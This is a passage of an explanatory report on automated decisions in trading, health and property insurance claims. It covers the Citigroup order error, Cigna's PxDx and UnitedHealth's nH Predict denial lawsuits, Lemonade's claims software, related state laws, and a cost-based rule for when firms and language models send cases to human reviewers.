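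According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and they stopped $248 billion of the order. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, suggests that the design of the warnings may have taught traders to click past them.

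The software that received the order immediately stopped another $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces over what was meant to be a full day. As it sold, other automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. In total, limits the trader could not override stopped about 94% of the original order. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

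Monitoring staff did not stop the mistaken order. One team was covering for absent colleagues and did not respond to 284 alerts. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other British regulator involved, a second team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

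A hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had none. London's $2 billion limit on each company's shares was far too high to help, and Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. The bank had also raised the threshold of another control when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not checked since whether the new level was effective. The two regulators fined the company a total of about £61.6 million.

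## Health insurance claims: automatic payment and disputed denials

State laws commonly give American health insurers 30 to 45 days to pay a claim, but insurers automate the work because they receive so many claims. KFF, a health policy research group, counted about 496 million in one year on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans (*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, 2026). At ten minutes each, processing them by hand would take about 41,000 person-years.

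Insurers call it auto-adjudication when software pays, reduces or denies a claim without anyone reading it. Companies that sell claims software often say that insurers handle about 80% of claims this way. The federal data that KFF analysed cannot confirm this figure, because insurers report how many claims they denied but not whether a person took part in the decisions.

### From the laboratory to the payment

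Suppose a laboratory charges $350 for a blood test. Its billing software sends the insurer a claim with codes for the patient, the test and the diagnosis that prompted it. The insurer's software checks eligibility, or whether the patient was insured on the day of the test. It then applies coding edits, rules that catch invalid codes, duplicate bills and pairs of procedures that a provider should not bill together.

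Next the software looks up the price. If the laboratory belongs to the insurer's network, a contract fixes the price at, say, $120, whatever the laboratory charged. The software also applies the plan's benefit limits, such as a maximum number of physiotherapy visits a year, and works out the patient's share. This includes any unpaid part of the deductible, the amount patients cover themselves each year before the insurance starts. If the patient still has $50 of the deductible to pay and owes 20% of the remaining $70, the patient pays $50 + $14 = $64 and the insurer pays $56.

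The order of these steps varies, but the software pays each claim, denies it or sends it to a manual queue. A claim might go to the queue because the software can't match the laboratory to a contract, because the patient seems to have a second insurer, or because the amount exceeds a review threshold. Often an employee settles that one problem and sends the claim back to the software.

Pharmacy claims are faster because the customer is standing at the counter. The pharmacy sends the claim before it hands over the medicine, and a pharmacy benefit manager, the company that runs the plan's drug coverage, replies within seconds. The reply gives either the customer's price or a code for why the company refused the claim, such as a refill requested too early. The pharmacist can correct a clerical error like a mistyped date of birth and resend the claim on the spot.

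If the code means that the drug needs prior authorization (the insurer's approval before treatment), the pharmacist usually cannot solve the problem, and the customer may leave without the medicine. An automatic refusal at the pharmacy can delay treatment, whereas the laboratory submits its claim after the test, so a refusal affects only who pays.

### Paying, denying on a rule, and denying on medical grounds

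People who talk about "automated claims decisions" often mix up three decisions that need different information and put different people at risk.

When software pays a clean claim (one that is complete and passes every check), a mistake costs the insurer or the employer that funds the plan. The contract price limits the loss, and the insurer can later audit the laboratory that submitted the claim and ask for the money back. Insurers have good reason to look for these errors.

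When software denies a claim because the policy had expired or the laboratory billed twice, it applies a rule to facts already on the claim or in the insurer's records. If those facts are wrong, the provider can often correct them and resubmit the claim.

A denial for lack of medical necessity is a judgement about whether a particular patient needed a treatment. A claim contains codes, not the patient's medical record, so the software may lack the facts that would justify an exception. Many states require a doctor to make this decision.

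Medical necessity made up 5% of the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denying in-network claims in 2024. Administrative problems made up 25%, services the plan excludes 13%, and missing prior authorizations or referrals 9%. The largest category was "other", at 36%, so the true share of medical denials could be higher. The mix also varies greatly between insurers. At Molina Healthcare of Mississippi, medical necessity accounted for 38% of the reasons.

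Five percent of the roughly 79 million denial reasons that insurers reported is about 4 million. Doctors spending ten minutes on each would need about 670,000 hours, or 330 person-years. The volume of claims makes it impractical for people to read every one, but doctors could still read the medical denials.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cost better explains why insurers automated medical denials. In March 2023 the investigative news organization ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system that the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Former executives said that denying a claim on medical grounds could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened it and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviewed it. Paying for a cheap test cost less than reviewing the claim.

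Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010, developed a cheaper way to deny such claims. His team listed the diagnoses that justified each test or procedure, and Cigna named the list PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the diagnosis and procedure codes on a claim with the list. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial, and a medical director signs off on these denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

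Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full medical review cost even $200, each denial would have lost money. Cigna added the test. The software replaced automatic payment with automatic denial, rather than replacing doctors' work, and produced denials that would otherwise have been too expensive to issue.

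In the same presentation, the company acknowledged that patients might pay more and would have a "negative customer experience". Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a $350 bill when Cigna refused to pay for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to discover one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it was justified, and Cigna paid.

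Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. A later statement, which Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes, gives a fuller defence. PxDx covers common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, and the review happens after the patient has received them, so it never stops anyone's care. Most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim. Cigna also says that PxDx speeds up payment, does not use AI or an algorithm, and resembles reviews that Medicare has used for many years. (Medicare is the federal insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over.)

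The point about timing is correct, and it means the direct harm is only financial. But when a network contract stops a laboratory from billing the patient, the laboratory, not Cigna or its clients, bears the cost of a wrong denial. PxDx may not use machine learning, but software that checks claims against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

The comparison with Medicare is partly right. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic coding checks do not reject claims on medical grounds, but Medicare does compare some laboratory tests with published lists of diagnoses, which is close to what PxDx does. The practice is therefore less unusual than it may seem from the 1.2-second figure, though this does not show whether Cigna kept its promises to its members.

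### The lawsuit over PxDx

Cigna members sued in July 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd generally had to assume at this stage that the members' allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish how PxDx worked.

Three of the six plaintiffs lost most of their claims because they could not show that PxDx had processed their bills. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that Cigna had not sent one to these three, who offered no evidence to the contrary. Apart from that letter, patients may have no way to find out which process denied their claim.

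The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, according to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He allowed some plaintiffs to continue with two other claims: that Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans, which said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and that it violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that its doctors did make the decisions, but the judge replied that the plan's wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

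In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both parties filed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they overturn denials on appeal when patients supply new evidence.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set a trial for November 30, 2027. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Cigna's reply is due in January 2027 under the parties' proposed schedule. The court has not decided whether the use of PxDx broke the law.

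### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth involves much larger sums and patients who are still receiving care. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the program nH Predict for patients in skilled nursing facilities, where many older people recover after leaving hospital. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry, the program compares a patient with a database of about 6 million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

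Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit that accuses the company of using nH Predict in place of doctors. The main statements about the program come from different sources and have different standing:

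| Statement | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors in decisions to end coverage | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
| In 2023, naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days | Internal documents, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered | No trial has tested it |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | Senate investigation, October 2024 | An official finding, but not proof of the cause |
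| nH Predict has a 90% error rate | The plaintiffs | The share of appealed denials that patients won, not of all denials |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the Senate's finding. UnitedHealth showed that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also treat patients after a hospital stay. A rise in denials across all post-hospital care could therefore come partly from naviHealth's other policies or its staff.

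The 1% target would matter more than the accuracy of the prediction. If a program predicts 20 days, the target allows a difference of about five hours. A case manager who believed the patient needed 30 days would have to miss the target to say so. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, published by the trade publication Becker's, reports that Optum, a UnitedHealth division, points out that naviHealth is not generative AI. That does not answer the plaintiffs' complaint, because even a simple prediction can become a decision if staff are afraid to depart from it.

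In February 2025 the court let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated its staff. UnitedHealth can keep the program's data, rules and source code private, so the case may show how employees used the predictions but not how good they were.

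UnitedHealth was still trying to add a new defence in August 2026, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). By October, the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients.

### What appeals can and cannot tell an insurer

HealthCare.gov insurers denied 19% of in-network claims in 2024, or about 85 million. Individual insurers' denial rates ranged from 3% to 36%. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed, according to KFF.

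| Denials | Share that patients appealed | Share of appeals that patients won |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | about 34% |
| Medicare Advantage plans, prior authorization, 2023 | about 12% | more than 80% |
| nH Predict denials, according to the lawsuit | about 0.2% | about 90% |

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that Medicare pays for. The figures for them and for the lawsuit come from HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients may appeal prior authorization denials more often because they have not yet received the treatment. Someone whose laboratory has already written off a $120 test has little reason to appeal. Many people also do not know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% believed they could appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

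Success rates on appeal, whether 34% or 90%, cannot establish a program's overall error rate. People are more likely to appeal when the bill is large, their doctor helps or the mistake is obvious, and providers correct many clerical errors by resubmitting claims without an appeal. The HealthCare.gov insurers reversed about one in 900 in-network denials on appeal, or roughly 90,000. Insurers would have wrongly denied about 29 million claims if the appealed denials were typical, but only 90,000 if patients had appealed every wrong denial, and neither assumption is realistic.

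This resembles the selective labels problem in card payments, but an insurer, unlike a bank, could find out whether a refusal was right by having a doctor read the patient's record. Like the banks that check random payments, it could have doctors review the full records for 1,000 randomly chosen medical denials. If 100 proved wrong, its estimated error rate would be about 10%, give or take two percentage points. At a few hundred dollars per review, this would cost several hundred thousand dollars, while Muney believes that PxDx has saved billions.

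Insurers have little financial reason to run such a check because they usually keep the money when they wrongly deny a claim. Banks, by contrast, often lose money when they approve a fraudulent payment. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 890 of the 17,800 people denied the nerve test each year would appeal, and even if all of them won, Cigna and its clients would keep 95% of the $2.4 million in savings. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said that denying everything and waiting for appeals makes sense "from a cost perspective", though he had no part in developing PxDx. Competition does give insurers some reason to avoid angering employers and patients.

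### Rules that require a person for denials

Several states now require human review of medical denials. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make the decision, considering the patient's own circumstances. Texas has prohibited automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona's rule, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

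These laws let software approve claims and requests without human review. That makes sense, because the insurer has a financial reason to catch wrong approvals and patients rarely object to them. Requiring a person to check approvals would slow millions of payments and mainly protect the insurer.

The laws also leave many automatic denials unregulated. Most rules about medical necessity do not cover denials for coding errors or missing paperwork, which are far more common. A mismatch between a test and a diagnosis could count as a coding error or a question of medical necessity, depending on how the insurer words the denial. State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and these plans cover most insured Americans under 65. KFF notes that Congress has passed no law specifically on AI, while the Trump administration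 opposes state regulation of it.

The federal government is testing AI in traditional Medicare, the part of the program it runs directly. The WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in six states and covers selected services. Technology companies review requests for these services before treatment, or the claims before payment if the provider didn't submit a request. Medicare lets the companies recommend approval automatically but requires a licensed clinician to decide on a denial.

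Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for how well they perform on other measures. This gives them a stronger reason to deny than to approve, which makes the clinician's independence especially important. KFF says little public information exists about the technology. Without data on reversal rates and the time clinicians spend on each case, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard works.

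### Whether a quick signature is a review

When Cigna was using PxDx, California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent professional to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that it met this rule because a doctor signed each PxDx denial. Judge Drozd rejected the argument for now, reasoning that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not oversee the algorithm. A new law that requires only a doctor's signature could also fail to ensure that oversight.

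A person reading at a normal 250 words a minute reads five words in 1.2 seconds. That is too little time to read a procedure, a diagnosis and a coverage policy, as Cigna says its doctors did. If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors could not have examined most of the claims individually, and the denials were fully automated except for the signature. Cigna will have a much better case if it proves the figure wrong.

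Cigna could reasonably say that reading each claim would add little. If the list is sound and the two codes are the only information available, a doctor will reach the same answer as the software. Doctors' time might be better spent improving the list, which affects thousands of patients at once. But this argument supports automating the denials openly, and it contradicts a promise that a doctor will decide each case. Former Cigna doctors also complained that the claims lacked basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. A reviewer can catch an exception only with information the software did not use, enough time to read it and the freedom to disagree.

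An insurer can test for this by adding 100 denials it knows to be wrong to a medical director's usual batches and counting how many the director rejects. A director who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would probably approve nearly all of the wrong ones.

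## Property and motor claims: payment without an adjuster

A laboratory bills a health insurer in standard codes, but a home or car insurer usually starts with a customer's account of what happened and often pays that customer. Home and car insurers therefore employ claims adjusters to question customers, inspect damage and decide what to pay.

### What an adjuster decides

Suppose a woman reports that a thief took a $900 laptop from her flat. An adjuster has to decide whether the policy covers the loss, what caused it, how much the insurer owes, and whether the claim is honest. Software can sometimes answer these questions from a form, a photograph or sensor data.

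| Question | What software can use | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Policy records, and the date and type of loss on the form | Exclusions that depend on the cause |
| Cause | A police report, or a sensor reading such as a car's record of a crash | Damage that looks the same whatever caused it |
| Amount | A receipt, or photographs of a damaged car | Damage behind a panel or a wall |
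| Fraud | Patterns across many claims | A believable false claim from a new customer |

For a stolen laptop, software can check the policy dates, subtract a $250 deductible from the $900 price on the receipt and pay $650. It can't confirm that the theft happened, but an adjuster usually couldn't either, so the insurer loses little by paying at once.

A claim for a stained ceiling is harder to settle without an adjuster. American home policies commonly cover damage from a pipe that bursts suddenly but exclude damage from a leak that has gone on for months. A photograph of the stain fits either cause, so someone may have to open the ceiling and look.

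### Lemonade's claims program

Lemonade, an American insurer founded in 2015, sells renters, home, pet and car insurance. At the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with American regulators, its claims program, AI Jim, took the first report of 96% of claims, and the company automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. People therefore finished about 41 of every 100 claims after the program had started them.

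The customer supplies receipts or notes of where and when she bought the item, sometimes adds a police report, and records a video explaining what happened. The program can pay in as little as two seconds. Lemonade says it pays many simple theft claims and standard pet claims almost instantly, while some property damage and liability claims take longer. (A liability claim is one in which the customer may owe money to somebody else.)

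The program sends a claim to an employee if it is not authorized to settle it or has detected something suspicious. It chooses the employee by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. Another program then shows that person the customer's history, any fraud warnings and, where possible, whether the policy covers the loss. At the end of 2025, 382 of Lemonade's 1,282 employees held licences that states require for adjusting claims and similar work.

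Lemonade's description of this process gives no dollar limit on what the program may pay. The 55% is a share of claims, not of money paid. If the 55 automated claims in every 100 averaged $300 and the other 45 averaged $4,000, software would pay out only about 8% of the money. The 55% may also include automatic denials, since the program can decline claims as well as pay them.

The automated share also depends on what Lemonade sells. In the third quarter of 2026, Lemonade (2026) reported that its car premiums had grown 63% in a year, compared with 34% for the whole company. Car claims often involve injuries or disputes over who caused the crash, so the automated share could fall even if the software improves.

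Automation has made small claims much cheaper to handle. Lemonade says its cost of handling a pet claim fell from $65 to $14. If the whole $51 saving came from removing people, then on $300 vet bills the company could make payments a person would have refused on one in six of all its claims and still break even.

### Mistakes that the insurer never hears about

These company figures measure speed and cost, not whether customers received the right amount. Lemonade also reports that its pet loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, fell by 39 percentage points. That could mean it catches more fraud, charges higher prices or refuses more valid claims. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how often Lemonade reopens claims and how often it changes the result, or see an audit of randomly chosen decisions. The company lists wrong payments and wrong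 denials by its software among the risks to its business.

An insurer hears from some of the honest customers whose theft claims it refused, but customers who were paid for a laptop that was never stolen do not complain. An insurer that adjusted its software only in response to complaints would gradually pay too many false claims. Banks have the opposite problem with card payments, because they rarely learn which refusals were wrong.

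Lemonade says it tries to "decouple" its financial incentives from the amount it pays in claims. One method is reinsurance, in which other insurers take a share of its premiums and claims. Until June 2025 they took about 55%, so refusing a $1,000 claim saved Lemonade about $450, ignoring commissions. Their share then fell to about 20%, and in mid-2026 to about 18%, raising the saving to about $820.

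Lemonade's other method is to give some of the remaining money to charities that customers choose. Those donations were just over $2.1 million in 2025, about 0.3% of revenue, and the board can withhold them. Lemonade therefore gains from a wrong denial much as other insurers do, and more than it did two years ago. Its main reason to avoid wrong denials is probably commercial, since it advertises quick and easy payment.

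### Repair estimates from photographs

Car insurers can replace part of the adjuster's inspection with photographs. CCC Intelligent Solutions, which sells claims software to American insurers, makes a product called Estimate-STP, short for straight-through processing. Celent, a research firm that covers financial technology, describes how it works. The customer photographs the damage, and software applies the insurer's rules about which claims qualify. A model then drafts an estimate that lists the damaged parts, whether to repair or replace each one, the hours of labour and the taxes. The software then checks for anomalies and compares the estimate with the insurer's confidence threshold. The insurer can have an employee approve the result or let the software approve it, so some insurers may use the product only to draft estimates.

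Eight national insurers were using CCC's touchless estimating tool by January 2022, according to CollisionWeek's *CCC Reports 8 Auto Insurers Using its AI-Powered Touchless Estimating Solution* (2022). CCC also said that its AI had processed more than 9 million claims, but that total covers all its AI tools, including those that do only part of the work. Both figures are old and come from CCC, which sells the tool. CCC's *Insurance Claims Estimating* also describes a less automated arrangement in which customers send photographs and the insurer's appraisers write the estimates from their desks. This saves a trip to see the car, but a person still sets the amount.

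Photographs are less useful for appraising newer cars. Late in 2025, 28.3% of appraisals for repairable cars included a calibration, according to CCC data in Claims Journal (2026). A calibration resets the cameras and sensors used by features such as automatic braking. Software can look up whether a model has a radar unit behind its bumper, but a photograph of the dent won't show whether the unit is still aimed correctly.

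Car repairs give the insurer better feedback than thefts do. Suppose the software estimates $1,800, and the repair shop removes the bumper and finds another $700 of damage. The shop asks for the extra money, and the insurer learns of the mistake within weeks. But it learns nothing if the owner keeps the $1,800 and never repairs the car, and a shop has little reason to report that an estimate was too generous.

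When a car costs more to repair than it is worth, the insurer pays the car's market value. Owners of 90,000 used cars are disputing how State Farm, a large American insurer, calculated those values. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 10 to 7 that they could not sue as one group because State Farm was entitled to show that it had paid individual owners a fair price (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had supported State Farm, arguing that each valuation is a separate question, according to the Chamber's *Case Updates* page.

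The dispute is about the method of calculation, regardless of whether software or a person applied it. The ruling still matters for automation because software repeats its mistakes exactly. An error of $300 on each of 90,000 cars would total $27 million, but few owners would hire a lawyer over $300.

### Parametric cover

Parametric insurance needs no adjuster because the payment doesn't depend on the customer's damage. The insurer pays a fixed sum when a measurement passes a stated level, such as wind above 100 miles an hour at a particular weather station. Because the contract sets the trigger and the amount in advance, and customers can't fake a storm, software can decide payments using only the list of policies and the reading.

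Paying claims without an adjuster suits places where a visit would cost more than the payout. In 2023 Lemonade's charitable foundation and its partners, including the reinsurer Hannover Re, launched weather insurance for subsistence farmers in Kenya. Lemonade says the insurance has protected thousands of families.

The weakness of parametric insurance is that the measurement may not match the loss. Suppose a policy pays $100 if the nearest weather station records less than 200 millimetres of rain in the growing season. The station records 230, but a farm a few miles away gets only 150, and its crop fails. The farmer receives nothing, while in another year he might receive $100 after a good harvest. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. The farmer has no grounds for an appeal, since the software applied the contract correctly. A parametric insurer could therefore report no errors even if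 many of its customers received no payment in a drought.

The maximum payment on each policy is fixed, but the payments tend to fall due together. A single dry season could trigger 10,000 of these policies and cost the insurer $1 million, whereas laptop thefts happen independently. The insurer can plan for this because it knows the maximum total when it sells the policies.

### Why large losses still go to people

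A person's review is worth paying for when

*e* × *L* > *c*,

where *e* is the share of the payment that the review would save on average, *L* is the size of the claim and *c* is the cost of the review. With a $300 vet bill and a $51 review, the person would have to save 17% of the payment. With a $60,000 house fire and $2,000 for an adjuster's time, the person would have to save only 3.3%, so even an expensive inspection is easy to justify.

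Software is also likely to make more mistakes on large claims. A pet insurer sees thousands of ear infections and can learn what treatment normally costs. House fires differ in the building, the contents and the cause, and the insurer may not know the true cost until the owner has rebuilt, perhaps a year later. A large payment also gives a dishonest customer more reason to stage damage or forge invoices. When liability is disputed, someone may have to judge which of two contradictory accounts is more believable.

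Customers with serious damage also need help that a payment can't provide. After a fire or a major leak, Lemonade's staff contact the customer and arrange emergency repairs or temporary housing.

### The discrimination suit against State Farm

An insurer that pays simple claims automatically must also decide which claims are not simple. Customers with those claims wait longer and answer more questions, and a lawsuit against State Farm's home insurance company alleges that this happens to Black customers more often than to white customers.

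Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued State Farm in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, and Riian Wynn, also a Black homeowner, joined her the following March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, they allege that a program State Farm used to predict fraud was biased against Black homeowners. They want to represent Black policyholders in certain states who had to supply extra paperwork, dealt with claims staff at least three times before a decision, or waited more than a month. Most disputes about automated claims concern refusals by software, but the alleged harm here is being sent to a person while customers the software rated as low risk were paid sooner.

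State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that federal insurance law blocked the claims, and that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged a disparate impact, which occurs when a policy falls more heavily on one group even if nobody intended it to. In September 2023 the judge dismissed two of the Fair Housing Act claims but let a third continue. She found that the plaintiffs had offered statistics on racial disparities and plausibly connected them to State Farm's algorithms. As in the Cigna case, the ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

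In February 2024 another judge noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether such tools existed and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure" either. He ordered the parties to identify any tools first and postponed the exchange of claims data, which the plaintiffs would need to compare how State Farm treated similar claims from Black and white customers. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to make it disclose more. The parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, and no court had decided whether State Farm discriminated.

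In a second suit with similar allegations, two elderly, disabled homeowners in Alabama accuse State Farm of using discriminatory algorithms to delay and deny claims (Romero, 2025, *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination*).

### Florida's failed bill

Florida came close to regulating automated denials of property claims. House Bill 527 would have applied to insurers generally, including health plans and workers' compensation insurers, so it was much broader than the state laws on medical-necessity denials. Insurers could have used AI to help with claims, but not as the only basis for denying a claim or reducing a payment.

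A Florida bill on insurance claim denials would have required a qualified person to review the claim independently and apply the policy's terms, and denial letters to state that AI was not the only factor, according to AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026). AIF (Associated Industries of Florida), a business lobby, opposed the bill. An insurance committee approved it 18 to 0, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), and the full House passed it on March 5, 2026. It died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

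The bills' wording would have affected which decisions they covered. The House bill's summary refers to AI and machine learning, while the companion bill, in the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, also names algorithms. Cigna says that its PxDx list involves no AI, and an insurer could say the same of a simple rule that rejects late claims. If software valued a $7,000 repair at $4,000 from the start, the insurer could also argue that it had not reduced anything.

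Lemonade now sells renters insurance in every state. Under the House bill, its program could have kept paying Florida customers within seconds, but a person would have had to make any decision to deny a claim.

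## How firms decide which cases a person reviews

The comparison that sends a house fire to an adjuster and a vet bill to software applies to any automated decision. A firm should have a person review a case when the loss it expects from acting automatically exceeds the cost of the review. If *p* is the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *c* is the cost of a review, the firm should review when

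*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *L*.

Suppose a review costs $3 and an error costs $120. The firm should review every case whose chance of error is above 3 ÷ 120 = 2.5%. A case with a 1% chance of error has an expected loss of $1.20, so the firm saves money by letting the software act. At 10%, the expected loss is $12, so the firm saves money by reviewing the case.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, put the same rule in terms of confidence. They prove that a system should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least

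1 − *c* ÷ *L*,

which is 97.5% here, and that any other threshold costs more. The proof assumes that the system knows its chance of being right, that reviewers make no mistakes and that every error costs the same. Few firms can count on any of this.

When potential losses differ between cases, a firm that applies one score threshold to all of them reviews too many small cases and too few large ones. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the firm usually knows the amount at stake and can lower the threshold for large cases.

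### Estimating the chance of error

Software often produces a score that ranks cases correctly but is not a probability. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) scored 2.4 million cards from the payment company Worldline on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the cards that scored about 0.5, 0.35% were fraudulent, compared with 23% of those above 0.95 and 62% of those above 0.99. The scores were probably too high mainly because the model was trained on a balanced sample, in which fraud was far more common than in real life. A firm can correct for this by grouping past cases by score and counting how many in each group were fraudulent.

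DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant error in a system's confidence has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the system's confidence is 5 percentage points too high, it acts alone on cases where its true chance of being right is as low as 92.5%. The expected loss on a case at 92.5% is $9, three times the cost of reviewing it.

The researchers also tested how eight language models decide when to pass a case to a person. Each model received a case from real records, such as a hotel booking or a loan application, and was told how often a simple prediction rule had been right about similar cases. It predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. From these choices the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half of its cases to a person. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller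 model from the same company. Two other models would have passed along more than half of their cases even at perfect accuracy. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, which was between 75% and 80%. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, it is cheaper to have a person review any case the model has less than a 75% chance of getting right. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made the right choice in 62% of cases when the researchers didn't mention costs and 64% when they did. It reached 79% only when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% when it was told the costs and could reason at length.

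Training Qwen on worked examples of the calculation was more effective still. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on a film-preference task that was not in its training. But the model had not learned how accurate it was and took that figure from the prompt. When the researchers left the figure out, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

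The 38-point gap between two models from one company is important because it means a firm that replaces its model may unintentionally change how many cases reach a person. The exact thresholds don't matter much, since these models are no longer the newest and the tests of longer reasoning used only 50 cases per condition.

### Reviewers who make mistakes and queues that grow

A review is worth less if the reviewer might miss the error. If reviewers catch a share *s* of the errors they see, the threshold becomes *c* ÷ (*s* × *L*). With an 80% catch rate, it rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. If reviewers also wrongly reverse 1 in 100 correct decisions, at a cost of $120 each, the threshold rises to 4.3%.

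*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) includes reviewers' mistakes in its formula for the cost of automating fraud checks. If analysts would catch 80% of fraud, they would miss $200 of every $1,000. Compared with sending the cases to analysts, the bank therefore loses $800 more on $1,000 of fraud that the software approves and saves $200 on $1,000 of fraud that the software blocks.

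A firm may also have too few staff to review every case worth reviewing. Suppose the 2.5% threshold flags 5,000 cases a day and the staff can clear 2,000. If the firm keeps the threshold, the queue grows by 3,000 cases a day. After a week, 21,000 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait more than ten days. The firm does better if it reviews the 2,000 cases with the largest expected losses each day and lets the software decide the rest. In practice, the threshold is therefore set by how many cases the staff can review.

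The firm can still use the cost formula to check whether it has enough staff. If the 2,000th case has a 6% chance of error, its expected loss is $7.20, and one more review would save about $4. If the 3,000 unreviewed cases have an average error chance of 4%, their errors cost the firm $14,400 a day, while reviewing them would cost $9,000.

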